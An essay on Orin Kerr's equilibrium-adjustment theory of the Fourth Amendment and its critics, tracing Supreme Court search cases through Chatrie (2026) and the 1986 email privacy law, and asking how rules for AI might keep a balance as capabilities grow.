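# Equilibrium adjustment as a model for updating AI rules as capabilities grow

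## The theory of equilibrium adjustment

Equilibrium adjustment means changing a legal rule to restore the balance of power between two sides after technology has shifted it. The law professor Orin Kerr coined the term in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) to describe how the US Supreme Court treats police searches. The Court tends to tighten the rules when a new device makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and to loosen them when a new device helps criminals hide evidence. Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence face a similar problem at a faster pace, since a rule that fits this year's systems may be too weak or too strict for next year's. Can lawmakers write AI rules that keep a balance as capabilities grow, instead of relying on judges or a later legislature to notice that it has been lost?

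Drafters of AI rules already have several devices that might help keep a balance as capabilities grow. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A threshold is the value at which a rule begins to apply. In AI law, this is often an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability trigger changes someone's duties once tests show that an AI system can do a specified thing, such as breaking into a computer network unaided. Whether any of these devices keeps a balance depends on which balance its drafters had in mind and how they expected to notice a shift. Kerr's theory may help with both questions, partly because its critics have identified its weaknesses.

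### A world without tools

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures," and courts have derived from that phrase hundreds of rules that look arbitrary when compared. To search a house, the police ordinarily need a warrant, which is a judge's permission based on probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime). To search a car, they need probable cause but no warrant. They need a warrant to listen to a phone call, but the amendment puts no limit on recording the numbers a suspect dials. Kerr set out to show that there is a pattern in this body of law, which scholars have long called a mess.

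Kerr's argument starts from an imaginary time, Year Zero, in which neither criminals nor police have any tools, such as cars, guns, telephones or fingerprint kits. An officer may watch people in public and ask them questions, but needs probable cause to arrest somebody and ordinarily needs a warrant to break into a home. Kerr takes these rules from real law, where they date from the founding of the United States and have hardly changed since. Together the rules set a level of police power. Kerr doesn't claim that this level is correct; it may be too high or too low. The argument depends only on the level staying the same as long as nobody invents anything.

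New technology can change how much power the police have even when the rules stay the same. A flashlight lets an officer see into places that darkness used to hide, and a telephone lets conspirators talk without going out where an officer could see them. Judges who want to restore the earlier level of police power have to change the rules. Kerr compares them to drivers trying to hold a constant speed over mountains, who press the gas on climbs and ease off on descents. If speed stands for police power, a climb is a technology that hides evidence, and the extra gas is a looser rule.

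The comparison makes the judges' task look easier than it is, because a driver has a speedometer. Courts can't measure police power directly, and crime rates, police budgets and the criminal law all change at the same time. Kerr therefore claims only that judges try to restore the old balance, and takes no position on whether they succeed. He also thinks they respond only to changes large enough to transform what the police can do.

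He sorts the occasions for adjustment into six scenarios:

- The government gets a new tool. In the 1980s police used hidden radio beepers to follow suspects' property. The Supreme Court allowed this on public roads in 1983, and in 1984 required a warrant once the beeper gave away what was inside a house. The police ended up with roughly the powers of an officer tailing the car.
- Criminals get a new tool. Cars let bootleggers move liquor quickly and out of sight, and in 1925 the Court let officers search cars without a warrant.
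- New crimes and practices appear. Evidence of an antitrust offense sits in company papers, and prosecutors often can't show probable cause until they have read them. In 1906 the Court freed subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents, from the standard that governs warrants.
- Both sides use the same tool. A phone call replaces a private meeting and also the trip across town to get there. The police need a warrant to hear the call, as they would to enter the room, and none to learn which number the suspect dialed, as they would need none to watch the trip.
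- Nothing relevant changes. Undercover agents still work by gaining a suspect's trust, and the old rule, under which the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict them, still holds.
- One side tries to defeat the other's methods. A California man grew marijuana behind a ten-foot fence, so the police borrowed an airplane and looked down from about 1,000 feet. In 1986 the Court held that this was not a search. Building a fence had bought him no extra protection.

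The best evidence of intentional adjustment concerns the car. In his opinion in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned from history that officers had long searched ships without warrants, and that a car carries goods much as a ship does. Kerr also cites the government's brief, which argued that the common law had struck a proper balance between public authority and personal liberty and that the car had disturbed it. Taft himself had written to his brother in 1923 that the car helped criminals escape punishment and that "we haven't as yet neutralized its effect." Taft and the government were thus describing an adjustment in nearly Kerr's terms, almost ninety years before he named it. But Kerr admits that the earlier limits on stopping wagons and carriages are unclear, because no one seems ever to have challenged such a stop in court. So although the brief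 and Taft's letter show that they wanted to restore the old balance, we can't tell whether the 1925 rule did.

Restoring a balance is only one way a legal system can respond to technological change. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and that power grew as railways, telephones and the internet tied the states' economies together. No justice proposes to shrink it to restore the states' eighteenth-century share of power. Kerr himself notes that judges in commerce cases treat new technology as a reason for the balance to move, whereas equilibrium adjustment "always plays defense." He also leaves some search law outside the theory, including the remedies for illegal searches. It may be admirable for a legislature to use AI law to give some group more power than it ever had, but that isn't equilibrium adjustment.

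Kerr's most practical argument for restoring the earlier balance is that judges know very little about what a proposed rule would do to crime or to privacy, and can't work it out from first principles. They do, however, have experience of the old rule under the old facts. He compares this to dressing for the evening. Someone who was comfortable in a light jacket and hears that the temperature has dropped fifteen degrees picks a heavier one without calculating heat loss. The method shows when to adjust and in which direction, but by Kerr's own account it gives little help with how much, which is a problem for anyone who has to put a number in a statute.

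He adds that nine judges decide more coherently when they share an aim. He imagines a court on which three justices always follow the closest precedent, two always give new facts the highest protection, two always give them the lowest, and two weigh each case afresh. That court would vote five to four to require warrants for car searches and seven to two to leave GPS tracking unregulated, a combination nobody would have chosen. The example is artificial, with voting blocs picked to produce this kind of result, but committees that draft AI rules will recognize the problem.

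### Waiting, or making rules that expire

Kerr argues that adjustment works only if a court knows how much difference a technology has made, which it can't know while the technology or the way people use it is still changing. A court that rules early may adjust in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount, or may write its rule for the wrong category of thing. His usual example is *Olmstead*, the 1928 wiretapping decision, which the Supreme Court didn't overturn until 1967. Courts can therefore either wait until the technology and its uses have settled, or rule early and treat the ruling as temporary.

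Kerr finds a recent case of each. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a police officer's employer had read the messages on his work pager. The justices decided the case on a narrow ground and declined to say whether the Fourth Amendment protects such messages in general. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned of the risk of error before a technology's "role in society has become clear." Justice Antonin Scalia objected that judges have a duty to decide, however fast the times are changing. Yet Kerr notes that Scalia had himself written something close to a temporary rule in *Kyllo* (2001), which required a warrant for heat sensors at least while the public did not generally use them. By 2011 shops were selling simple infrared thermometers for about $50, and it was no longer clear whether the requirement still held. This is a weakness in temporary rules of this type. Scalia made the rule depend on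 how widely the public used the sensors but named nobody to announce when that had changed.

Kerr prefers that courts delay, for two reasons. First, their silence encourages the legislature to act, and he thinks statutes adapt better than precedents amid rapid change. Even a tentative ruling may persuade Congress that the judges are dealing with the matter. Second, an early mistake postpones the right answer. The Court took thirty-nine years to correct its wiretapping decision, and Kerr supposes it would have done better sooner without that precedent, though he grants that nobody can know. *Davis v. United States*, a 2011 case that Kerr argued before the Court and lost, has made such mistakes even harder to correct. Evidence that the police gathered in reasonable reliance on a binding precedent now stays in the case even if the defendant gets that precedent overturned, so defendants have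 little reason to try. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* recounts that Kerr later suggested the decision might help explain why the Court then went years without taking a Fourth Amendment case.

AI's abilities change from month to month, which makes it exactly the kind of technology Kerr thinks courts should leave alone. His preference for delay applies much less well to AI. One reason for delay is to leave room for the legislature, but that gives the legislature itself no reason to wait. Another is that a court's precedent lasts until someone overturns it, whereas a statute with a sunset clause lapses unless someone acts. Legislatures can renew a bad law out of habit, so the danger is smaller with such statutes but doesn't disappear. Waiting for AI to settle could also mean waiting through the whole period in which the rules matter most. For AI, then, temporary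 rules, which Kerr ranks second, look like the main option, and they need to be written better than the one about heat sensors.

### Translation before Kerr, and guns after him

The idea of changing a rule to preserve its meaning or effect is older than Kerr's article. Lessig (1993), in *Fidelity in Translation*, asked how judges could read an unchanged constitutional text in new ways and still be faithful to it. He answered that meaning depends on context as well as text. Just as a translator has to pick different words to preserve a sentence's meaning in a new language, a judge may have to pick a different reading to preserve a clause's meaning in a new age. Lessig worked through ten examples of changed readings that he thought could be defended this way. Kerr acknowledges Lessig's influence and calls equilibrium adjustment a specific sort of translation, one that preserves a level of police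 power.

Lessig also saw a limit that Kerr's article mostly passes over. Balkin (2020), reviewing a later book of Lessig's, describes it as a conflict between the justices' fidelity to the Constitution's meaning, which may call for a bold translation, and their fidelity to their role as a court of law. Lessig argues that when justices can't satisfy both, they give up the translation. An adjustment can therefore be right in substance and still be more than an institution can make without compromising its role. Regulators are in much the same position if they have to move a threshold by a factor of ten on their own authority.

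Others have tried to apply the theory to gun law. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020) notes that the right to keep and bear arms also implies some original division of power, which deadlier weapons and changing customs have disturbed. The theory is harder to apply to guns because Kerr had to consider only one balance, between the police and the individual, while guns involve several: criminals and individuals, criminals and police, police and individuals, and the military against both criminals and individuals. The starting point is also unclear, since a Year Zero might have no standing army. Miller (2021) makes a modest scholarly case for the theory in *Second Amendment Equilibria*. He thinks it may give courts some help with the problem and a vocabulary for what they are trying to do. AI resembles guns more than police searches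 here, because many parties hold the tool and each stands in a different relation to the others.

The theory has been successful in search law. Stanford Law School reports that in his later book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, Kerr points to two cellphone rulings, from 2014 and 2018, and calls equilibrium adjustment "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology." The 2014 ruling was unanimous, but the 2018 ruling was five to four, so agreeing on the method doesn't guarantee agreement on the outcome.

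### Whose balance, and from when?

Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, made the fullest criticism in *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011). He argued that the theory is originalism in disguise. Originalism is the view that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when it was adopted. Any theory that measures today's law against a Year Zero, he wrote, has the same problems. Historians don't know enough about eighteenth-century practice, and many modern searches, such as drug tests in schools or checkpoints at airports, have no early counterpart. Values also change, so people who have read Orwell and seen modern police states may reasonably want more protection from secret agents and stored data than the colonists did.

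Slobogin also denied that the theory explains the cases. He argued that a colonial investigator would have needed superhuman abilities or hundreds of colleagues to learn what the beeper and telephone rulings let the government find out, because GPS devices can follow a traveler for months and phone records list everyone a person calls. The Court lets the government collect bank records without a warrant by likening a bank to an informer, though nobody in 1791 kept records of most transactions. On his reading, some decisions give citizens more privacy than they would have had in Year Zero, and others give the state more power. He added that judges seem to start from different baselines and that the theory provides no way to choose among them.

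In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), Kerr replied that Slobogin had mistaken a thought experiment for a fixed historical date. The baseline is whatever balance held before the change that prompted the case, which need not be the balance of 1791. Some of the clearest adjustments came from justices who were not originalists, and Justice Hugo Black attacked one such adjustment, *Katz*, on originalist grounds. *United States v. Jones*, decided weeks after the 2011 article, gave Kerr further support. The police had tracked a man's car by GPS for twenty-eight days, and all nine justices found that this was a search. Scalia, writing for the majority, used the privacy of 1791 as his baseline. Justice Samuel Alito used the time before computers, when following a car for that long would have taken a large team of agents, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor used the time before the digital age. Kerr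 counts all three opinions as equilibrium adjustment.

This seems right as a reply to the charge of originalism. But if any moment before the change can serve as the baseline, the result depends a good deal on which moment a judge picks, and the theory doesn't specify one. Kerr concedes that judges can use different reference points and reach different results, and that the theory frames the debate without settling it. He regards this as realism about a body of law that generalist judges have built over many decades. He also treats the complaint about changing values as answered once the charge of originalism is, but there he moves too fast. A baseline from 1995 still freezes people's values, though more recent ones than a baseline from 1791 would.

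Scott Greenfield, a criminal defense lawyer, accepted the theory as a description of what judges do but rejected it as a guide to what they should do. In *Kerr's Balancing Act* (2011), a post on his blog Simple Justice, he asked whose balance the judges are measuring. Kerr's stories pit police against criminals. A criminal gains an advantage by using a telephone, and the police restore the balance with a device that records the numbers he dials. But the police can also use the device on an innocent person, who gained no advantage that needed offsetting. Greenfield's example was New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which, by his figures, officers searched 600,000 people a year and found something illegal on 5 percent of them. He also worried that five justices, all with a stake in the existing order, decide what counts as balance for everybody else.

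Kerr's 2012 reply deals only with Slobogin, but his original article contains part of an answer to Greenfield. Kerr describes the Year Zero balance as one between government power and individual rights, and he says judges tighten the rules because they fear the state will abuse its power, which is a concern for innocent people. Greenfield still has a point about the cases that loosen the rules. When the Court relaxed the law on car searches to catch bootleggers, it relaxed it for every driver. A rule adjusted for the most dangerous users of a technology also affects all the others, and the same will be true of AI.

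Sanchez (2011) criticized the word "balance" itself in *The Trouble With "Balance" Metaphors*, after reading Kerr's paper before its publication. He argued that because one side of a pair of scales can rise only if the other falls, the metaphor leads people to mistake any loss of privacy for a gain in security. It also makes any upset balance seem like a change for the worse, although someone who owns a perfectly balanced portfolio and receives free shares is better off. Scales also compare things only by weight, but privacy is a bundle of different interests, including the seclusion of the home and freedom from constant monitoring, and nobody has said what common unit would let a judge weigh them against security.

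Kerr accepts the picture that Sanchez dislikes, at least for search law. He ends his article by saying that the field resembles a zero-sum game, in which every decision falls somewhere on a line between less police power and more. That may be fair for policing, but it is doubtful for AI, where a cheap safety test might protect the public a great deal and cost the developer very little. A drafter who thinks only of balance could miss such a measure, because it doesn't look like taking from one side to give to the other.

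### What a transfer to AI has to specify

Kerr thinks judges mostly adjust by instinct. Someone drafting an AI rule meant to keep a balance has to spell out how the rule will adjust, which requires four decisions.

The baseline is the earlier balance that the rule should restore. Jones shows that sensible people can disagree widely about the baseline even when they agree on the result, so a statute that doesn't state its baseline is likely to cause disputes later. The measure of change is what the rule-maker uses to detect that the balance has moved. Training compute is easy to count but only loosely tied to what a model can do. A capability trigger is more closely tied to it, but someone has to run the tests, and others have to trust the results. The adjuster may be a court, a legislature, an agency with standing authority or, in a self-adjusting rule, a formula that changes the threshold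 without a new law. The last decision is whether the rule changes on a fixed date, when a measurement crosses a line, or whenever the adjuster gets round to it.

The drafter can't settle any of these before choosing which balance to restore, and AI involves at least four. The balance between state and citizen is closest to Kerr's subject. Alito's reasoning about GPS applies to it almost unchanged, since an agency that once lacked the staff to watch all its camera footage may soon need no staff for it. The balance between developer and public is harder, because the industry is young and may never have had a settled division of power to return to. The balance between attackers and defenders in computer security resembles the telephone case because both sides use the same tool, so a rule that keeps a model from one may also keep it from the other. The fourth balance is between rival states.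 No court or legislature has authority over both, and each government will probably see the other's attempts to restore the balance as upsetting it.

Even this list may leave out a party. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers keep comparing AI to products, platforms or infrastructure, which results in overlapping and often contradictory regimes. It argues that these comparisons also hide a deeper change, because certain advanced systems are no longer merely instruments. In Kerr's theory, tools always belong to either the police or the criminals, so a system that acts partly on its own account would fit neither side. The more immediate difficulty is that the balances interfere with one another. A government that raises a compute threshold to help its companies keep up with a foreign rival also weakens the public's control over those companies.

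## Wiretaps, heat sensors and phone location: the courts' record

Kerr built his theory in 2011 from cases the Supreme Court had already decided, so we should expect it to fit them. The Court has since ruled on GPS trackers, the contents of phones and, twice, records of where phones have been. These later rulings are a fairer test of whether judges restore a balance. They also show how long judges take to do it, which matters to anyone inclined to leave AI rules to the courts.

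### From the wiretap to the heat sensor

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court held that federal agents who tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines had not conducted a search, because they never trespassed on his property. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, granted that the drafters of the Fourth Amendment could not have imagined a wiretap, but he thought they meant to protect privacy from unjustified government intrusion, "whatever the means employed." The Court accepted his conclusion in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after the FBI had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. Judges still use a test from a concurring opinion in *Katz*, under which the police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

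Together, the two rulings fit the theory, since the police gained a tool and the Court eventually restricted it. *Olmstead* alone is a counterexample, because the justices considered a new police power and declined to adjust. If a correction thirty-nine years later still counts in the theory's favor, it is hard to say what would count against it. The theory is perhaps best understood as a claim about where the Court ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

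*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is a clearer example. Federal agents aimed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from marijuana grow lamps. Scalia, writing for the majority, called this a search even though the device picked up no intimate details. His reason, that courts should preserve the "degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted," was close to Kerr's later theory. But he limited the rule to devices "not in general public use." This limit leaves open who decides when a device has spread that far, and it also works against the rule's purpose. Heat sensors threaten privacy most when they are cheap and every patrol car carries one, but by then the public may own them too, and the householder may have lost his protection. An AI law that copied Scalia's phrase would also weaken as the risk grew.

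### What it costs to follow a car

The Court did better with a reservation in *United States v. Knotts*, the 1983 case that let the police follow a beeper along public roads. The defendant warned that such a ruling would allow constant surveillance of any citizen, and the justices replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if that ever became possible. This reservation described the danger itself, whereas Scalia's phrase describes only how common a device is. As a result, *Knotts* didn't prevent the Court's decision in the GPS case, *United States v. Jones* (2012). But nobody was responsible for watching for the danger, and *Jones* came twenty-nine years after *Knotts*.

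Five justices decided *Jones* on the narrow ground that the police had trespassed by attaching a device to the car. An overlapping group of five objected to the tracking itself in two concurring opinions. Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones, such as the cost of a surveillance team. He gave no figures and would not say when tracking becomes a search, except that four weeks was too long.

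Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, presented their work as a way to make Kerr's theory measurable. They estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow one suspect in secret by different methods, excluding the price of equipment and the cost of reviewing the information afterwards.

| Method | Total for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent each | $184,800 | $275.00 |
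| One car following a beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

An agent costs about $50 an hour and a car about $5. Five of each cost $275 an hour, which over 28 days, or 672 hours, comes to the total of $184,800. A beeper needs only two agents in one car, plus four hours of agents' time to fit and remove it. A GPS device also takes four hours to fit and remove, at a cost of $200, plus a monthly fee of $40, but no agent has to follow anyone.

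Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb is that a new tracking method counts as a search if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. The beeper was 2.6 times cheaper than the five cars, so under this rule it isn't a search, which matches the 1983 ruling. GPS was 295 times cheaper than the beeper, so it is a search, which matches *Jones*. The two cases give only limited support for a threshold of ten, because any multiple between three and 294 would also have separated them. Bankston and Soltani admit that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they offer cost as one factor among several.

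Their choice of baseline causes more trouble. They compare each method with the previous generation of technology, following Kerr's reply to Slobogin that judges needn't go back to 1791. If three generations in a row each cut the cost to an eighth, none would meet the tenfold test, yet tracking would become 512 times cheaper. A rule-maker can avoid this by measuring from the last time the rule changed. Anyone who sets thresholds for AI faces the same problem, because many small improvements can add up to a large one.

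### Phones, and the records they leave

The police may ordinarily search what an arrested person is carrying, such as a handbag, without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court refused to extend this rule to phones because a phone holds much more personal information than a handbag. Smartphones were already everyday objects by then. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans owned one, and by 2025 the figure was 91 percent.

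The third-party doctrine made records held by a phone company a harder problem. Under that doctrine, which the Court applied in the 1970s, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give a business, such as checks handed to a bank or numbers dialed through a telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The majority held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine, partly because taking part in modern life requires a phone, so people don't really choose to share the data. It left open whether the police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

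As a technology spreads among the public, people may lose protection under *Kyllo* if the police use it against them, but they gain protection under *Carpenter* if their own use of it exposes them. Both results follow from asking what privacy people can reasonably expect, but only the *Carpenter* result helps to keep the old balance as technology spreads.

### A robbery in Midlothian

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court dealt with the question *Carpenter* had left open. On May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. In June they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were in a chosen area at a chosen time. This one was directed at Google and covered a circle with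 a 150-meter radius around the credit union. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had switched on, logged the positions of users' phones about every two minutes.

Google first gave the police anonymous records of 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including outside the circle. They then asked for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

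Lower courts disagreed about how *Carpenter* applied to Chatrie. The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. An appeals panel held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily given Google two hours of data. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had gone further, calling geofence warrants "modern-day general warrants," which no judge may issue.

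On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan argued that all of the Court's concerns about cell-tower records applied at least as strongly to Google's. Tower records had logged Carpenter's position an average of 101 times a day, while Location History typically logged a phone's position 720 times a day. The tower records placed him within a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Google could place Chatrie within about 20 meters and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. If 20 meters is the radius of a circle, that circle is roughly 250 to 8,000 times smaller than the sectors.

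The government mainly argued that two hours of data is too little to count. Kagan replied that one short trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also asked whether, if the police could have six hours of data without a warrant, an officer could ask for the morning, wait half an hour and ask for the afternoon. She thought the short window was more a convenience for the police than a limit on their power, since they could choose any two hours from a complete record of everybody's past.

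The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, which only about a third of Google's account holders do. At the hearing, its lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent did. Kagan asked whether people would then lose their rights when an app went out of fashion. She wrote that almost everything on a phone requires the user to agree to something, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

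Kagan rejected two numerical thresholds, one in hours and one in percentages of users. Her objections are strong for a judge, who must find a constitutional reason for choosing six hours over seven. They apply less to a legislature, which can pick a number, publish it in advance and change it later.

### Property and precedent

Gorsuch would drop the *Katz* test. He thinks it has no basis in the Constitution's text and leaves judges to guess what privacy people expect. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects," which in the eighteenth century meant personal property, and he argued that Chatrie owned his location records. Google's own terms called them the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete them. People can leave their property with someone else and still own it, as when a driver hands a car key to a valet. The law professor Matthew Tokson notes in *Chatrie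 and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026), on the blog Dorf on Law, that no other justice has joined Gorsuch in this approach over the past eight years.

The property theory would spare judges from deciding what balance once existed and how far it has moved. But Gorsuch takes part of his evidence of ownership from a contract that Google wrote. Users of a company with less generous terms might have less protection, although Gorsuch also relies on state laws that treat computer data as property.

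Alito, who had written influentially about the cost of surveillance in *Jones*, dissented. He had said in *Jones* that short-term tracking on public streets was acceptable, and he still thought so, which makes his dissent less of a reversal than it seems. A week of *Carpenter*'s tower records would contain about 700 readings, while two hours of Location History contain about 60, though each of the 60 is far more precise. He also argued that bank and card records reveal as much about a person as location does, and that the majority had not explained why the police still need no warrant for them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements, though she accepted *Carpenter*.

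Alito also accused the majority of rushing, only a year after the justices had promised caution about new technologies. He thought legislatures should be mainly responsible for regulating those technologies, and Kerr's case for delay rests partly on the same view.

### Did the Court restore a balance?

Kagan, writing for the Court, reasons much as Kerr does in his theory of equilibrium adjustment, though she never names the theory or writes of restoring a balance. She quotes Scalia's sentence about preserving the privacy of the founding era, compares Location History with what officers of an earlier age could do, and writes that new technology shouldn't change what people "had reasonably thought they could withhold from the Government." She cites Kerr's brief to the Court only about how well geofence warrants work and how specific a warrant must be.

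It is less clear whether the ruling restored the earlier balance. Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could have tailed Chatrie for two hours without a warrant. Kagan answered that no officer could have gone back in time to tail a man nobody yet suspected. Each is right about a different police power that could serve as the baseline. Two hours of data adds little to the power to follow a known person. But to discover who was near a building last month, the police once had to rely on witnesses, and now they had a record of everyone who had Location History switched on.

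Bankston and Soltani's estimates run into the same difficulty. They concluded that tracking a phone for any length of time is cheap enough to count as a search. But by their own figures, following a beeper for two hours costs about $410, while the phone companies' minimum charges were $30 at Sprint, $100 at T-Mobile and $125 at AT&T. Only Sprint's price passes the tenfold test, so a suspect's rights would depend on what his phone company charges. The comparison also assumes that the police are following someone in real time. A search of past movements has no earlier price to compare, because no number of agents could have done it.

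Kerr's own reactions suggest that the theory doesn't make such cases easy to predict. In a post on the trial judge's 2022 ruling, which Lawfare republished, he doubted that geofence warrants involve a search. After the Supreme Court hearing, Kerr (2026) wrote in *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument* that it had been "a good morning for the government." When the decision went the other way, he called it surprising in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. The home has traditionally had the strongest protection, he said, but people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones. Kerr doesn't say that the Court overcorrected, but if phones now have more protection than homes, the Court has done more than restore the earlier balance between privacy and police power.

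### What the ruling left open

The Court decided only that there had been a search, which would be lawful if the warrant was valid. It sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third steps were unlawful because the warrant let the police choose whom to investigate further without asking a judge. The police had at first demanded further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. According to Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, the majority also left open when the search took place. Gorsuch believes it began when Google queried its whole database, which would mean the police searched many millions of people to find one robber.

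Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it narrow and incremental, and notes that the justices didn't address whether the government may buy similar data from brokers. Tokson, in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), considers it momentous. He expects its reasoning about voluntary disclosure to cover much of what people do online, and probably also walking on sidewalks that facial-recognition cameras monitor.

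Tokson's prediction about the cameras bears most directly on AI, and the opinion gives it only mixed support. Kagan's worry about a searchable record of everyone's past applies to a city full of such cameras. But she also stressed that phones go with their owners into homes and doctors' offices, which street cameras do not. Tokson regrets that she dismissed the length of surveillance as a factor. An officer may photograph a house from the sidewalk, he points out, but a court that ignores duration can't easily distinguish that from a hidden camera that watches the house for months.

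AI would also change the cost estimates. Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of collecting information but not the cost of going through it. That was reasonable for tracking a car, because a GPS log is easy to read. With video, much of the expense has been paying people to watch. If software does the watching, the police could gain a great deal of power without any change in the cost of collecting footage, and a test based on collection costs would miss that gain.

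The ruling may also change how companies ask for consent. Kagan remarked that Google's permission screen had told users very little about what the company collected. Neil Buchanan, in Dorf on Law's *A Few Somewhat Random Reactions to the Court’s Latest Term, Part One* (2026), warns that companies' lawyers will take this remark as a reason to write fuller screens and then claim that users gave real consent. Kagan's main argument doesn't depend on the screen's wording, but Buchanan doubts that later judges will be so careful.

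### Seven years, and a change at Google

The delays in these cases are easy to measure, at least from when the police used the method to the year the Court ruled on it.

| Case | Method | Police used it | Court ruled | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead* | Wiretap | 1924 | 1928 | 4 |
| *Katz* | Listening device on a phone booth | 1965 | 1967 | 2 |
| *Kyllo* | Thermal imager | 1992 | 2001 | 9 |
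| *Jones* | GPS tracker | 2005 | 2012 | 7 |
| *Riley* | Search of a phone | 2009 | 2014 | 5 |
| *Carpenter* | Cell-tower records | 2011 | 2018 | 7 |
| *Chatrie* | Geofence warrant | 2019 | 2026 | 7 |

These figures understate the problem, because the police have usually used a method for some time before a case about it reaches the Court. The delay before *Katz* looks short unless it is counted from *Olmstead*, the 1928 decision that allowed wiretapping without a warrant. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, ten years before the ruling. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, when the lower courts were just beginning to consider the practice.

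Part of the delay comes from how cases reach the Court. Kerr (2026), in *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions*, complained that the justices had gone eight years without deciding a case on the Fourth Amendment and new technology. He added that winning would make no difference to Chatrie, since only one of the fifteen appeals judges thought the evidence should be thrown out. When Alito made a similar complaint, Kagan replied that the appeals court was free to reconsider. But Carpenter won in the Supreme Court and then lost on the same good-faith ground. The good-faith rule for warrants thus discourages challenges, as the *Davis* rule for precedents does.

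Google had already changed the balance on its own before the Court ruled. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Tokson traces the change to the hearing before the appeals panel, where the government was arguing that it needed no warrant. Google's move protected its users more than the justices did eleven months later, because the company can't hand over records it doesn't hold, even under a valid warrant. The police also lost a tool they could have kept using lawfully.

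Police still have other ways to find out who was near a crime. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that reverse-location searches have shifted to other sources, including tower dumps, in which phone companies disclose which phones connected to a particular tower. Alito thought it pointless to rule on a procedure that Google had made obsolete. But Kagan wrote her rule for phone location records in general, so it still covers companies that keep such records on their servers, whereas a rule limited to Location History would have been out of date when she announced it.

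## The 1986 email privacy law

Kerr wants judges to hold back on new technology partly so that Congress will write the rules. Congress did so for email in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, when few Americans had ever sent an email. The House committee sought "a fair balance" between citizens' expectations of privacy and the legitimate needs of law enforcement, according to its report, quoted in Burr (2010). But Congress assigned nobody to check whether the balance still held, and only a new law could change the rules. One rule, which weakens a message's protection after 180 days in storage, has outlasted the technology it was written for by decades.

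### Why 180 days made sense

Before 1986, federal wiretapping law didn't cover email. The Wiretap Act of 1968 required police to meet especially demanding warrant requirements before listening to a phone call, but it applied only to transmissions that carried a human voice, and only while they were under way. An email carries no voice, and it sits on a computer before the recipient reads it. The Fourth Amendment might not have covered email either, because under the third-party doctrine courts could treat a message on a company's computer like a check in a bank's files. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described the problem in 1985, and Congress acted a year later.

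Under the Stored Communications Act, the part of the Act that deals with stored messages, a message's protection depends on its age and the type of service. The police need a warrant to get an unopened message from an email provider if it has been stored for 180 days or less. For an older message they need only a subpoena, which a prosecutor can issue without a judge, or a court order that requires less than probable cause. If they use a subpoena or this kind of order, they have to notify the user, but they can often delay the notice for up to three months. Files that a customer sends to an outside company for storage or processing, as hospitals and banks did in the 1980s, also get the weaker protection.

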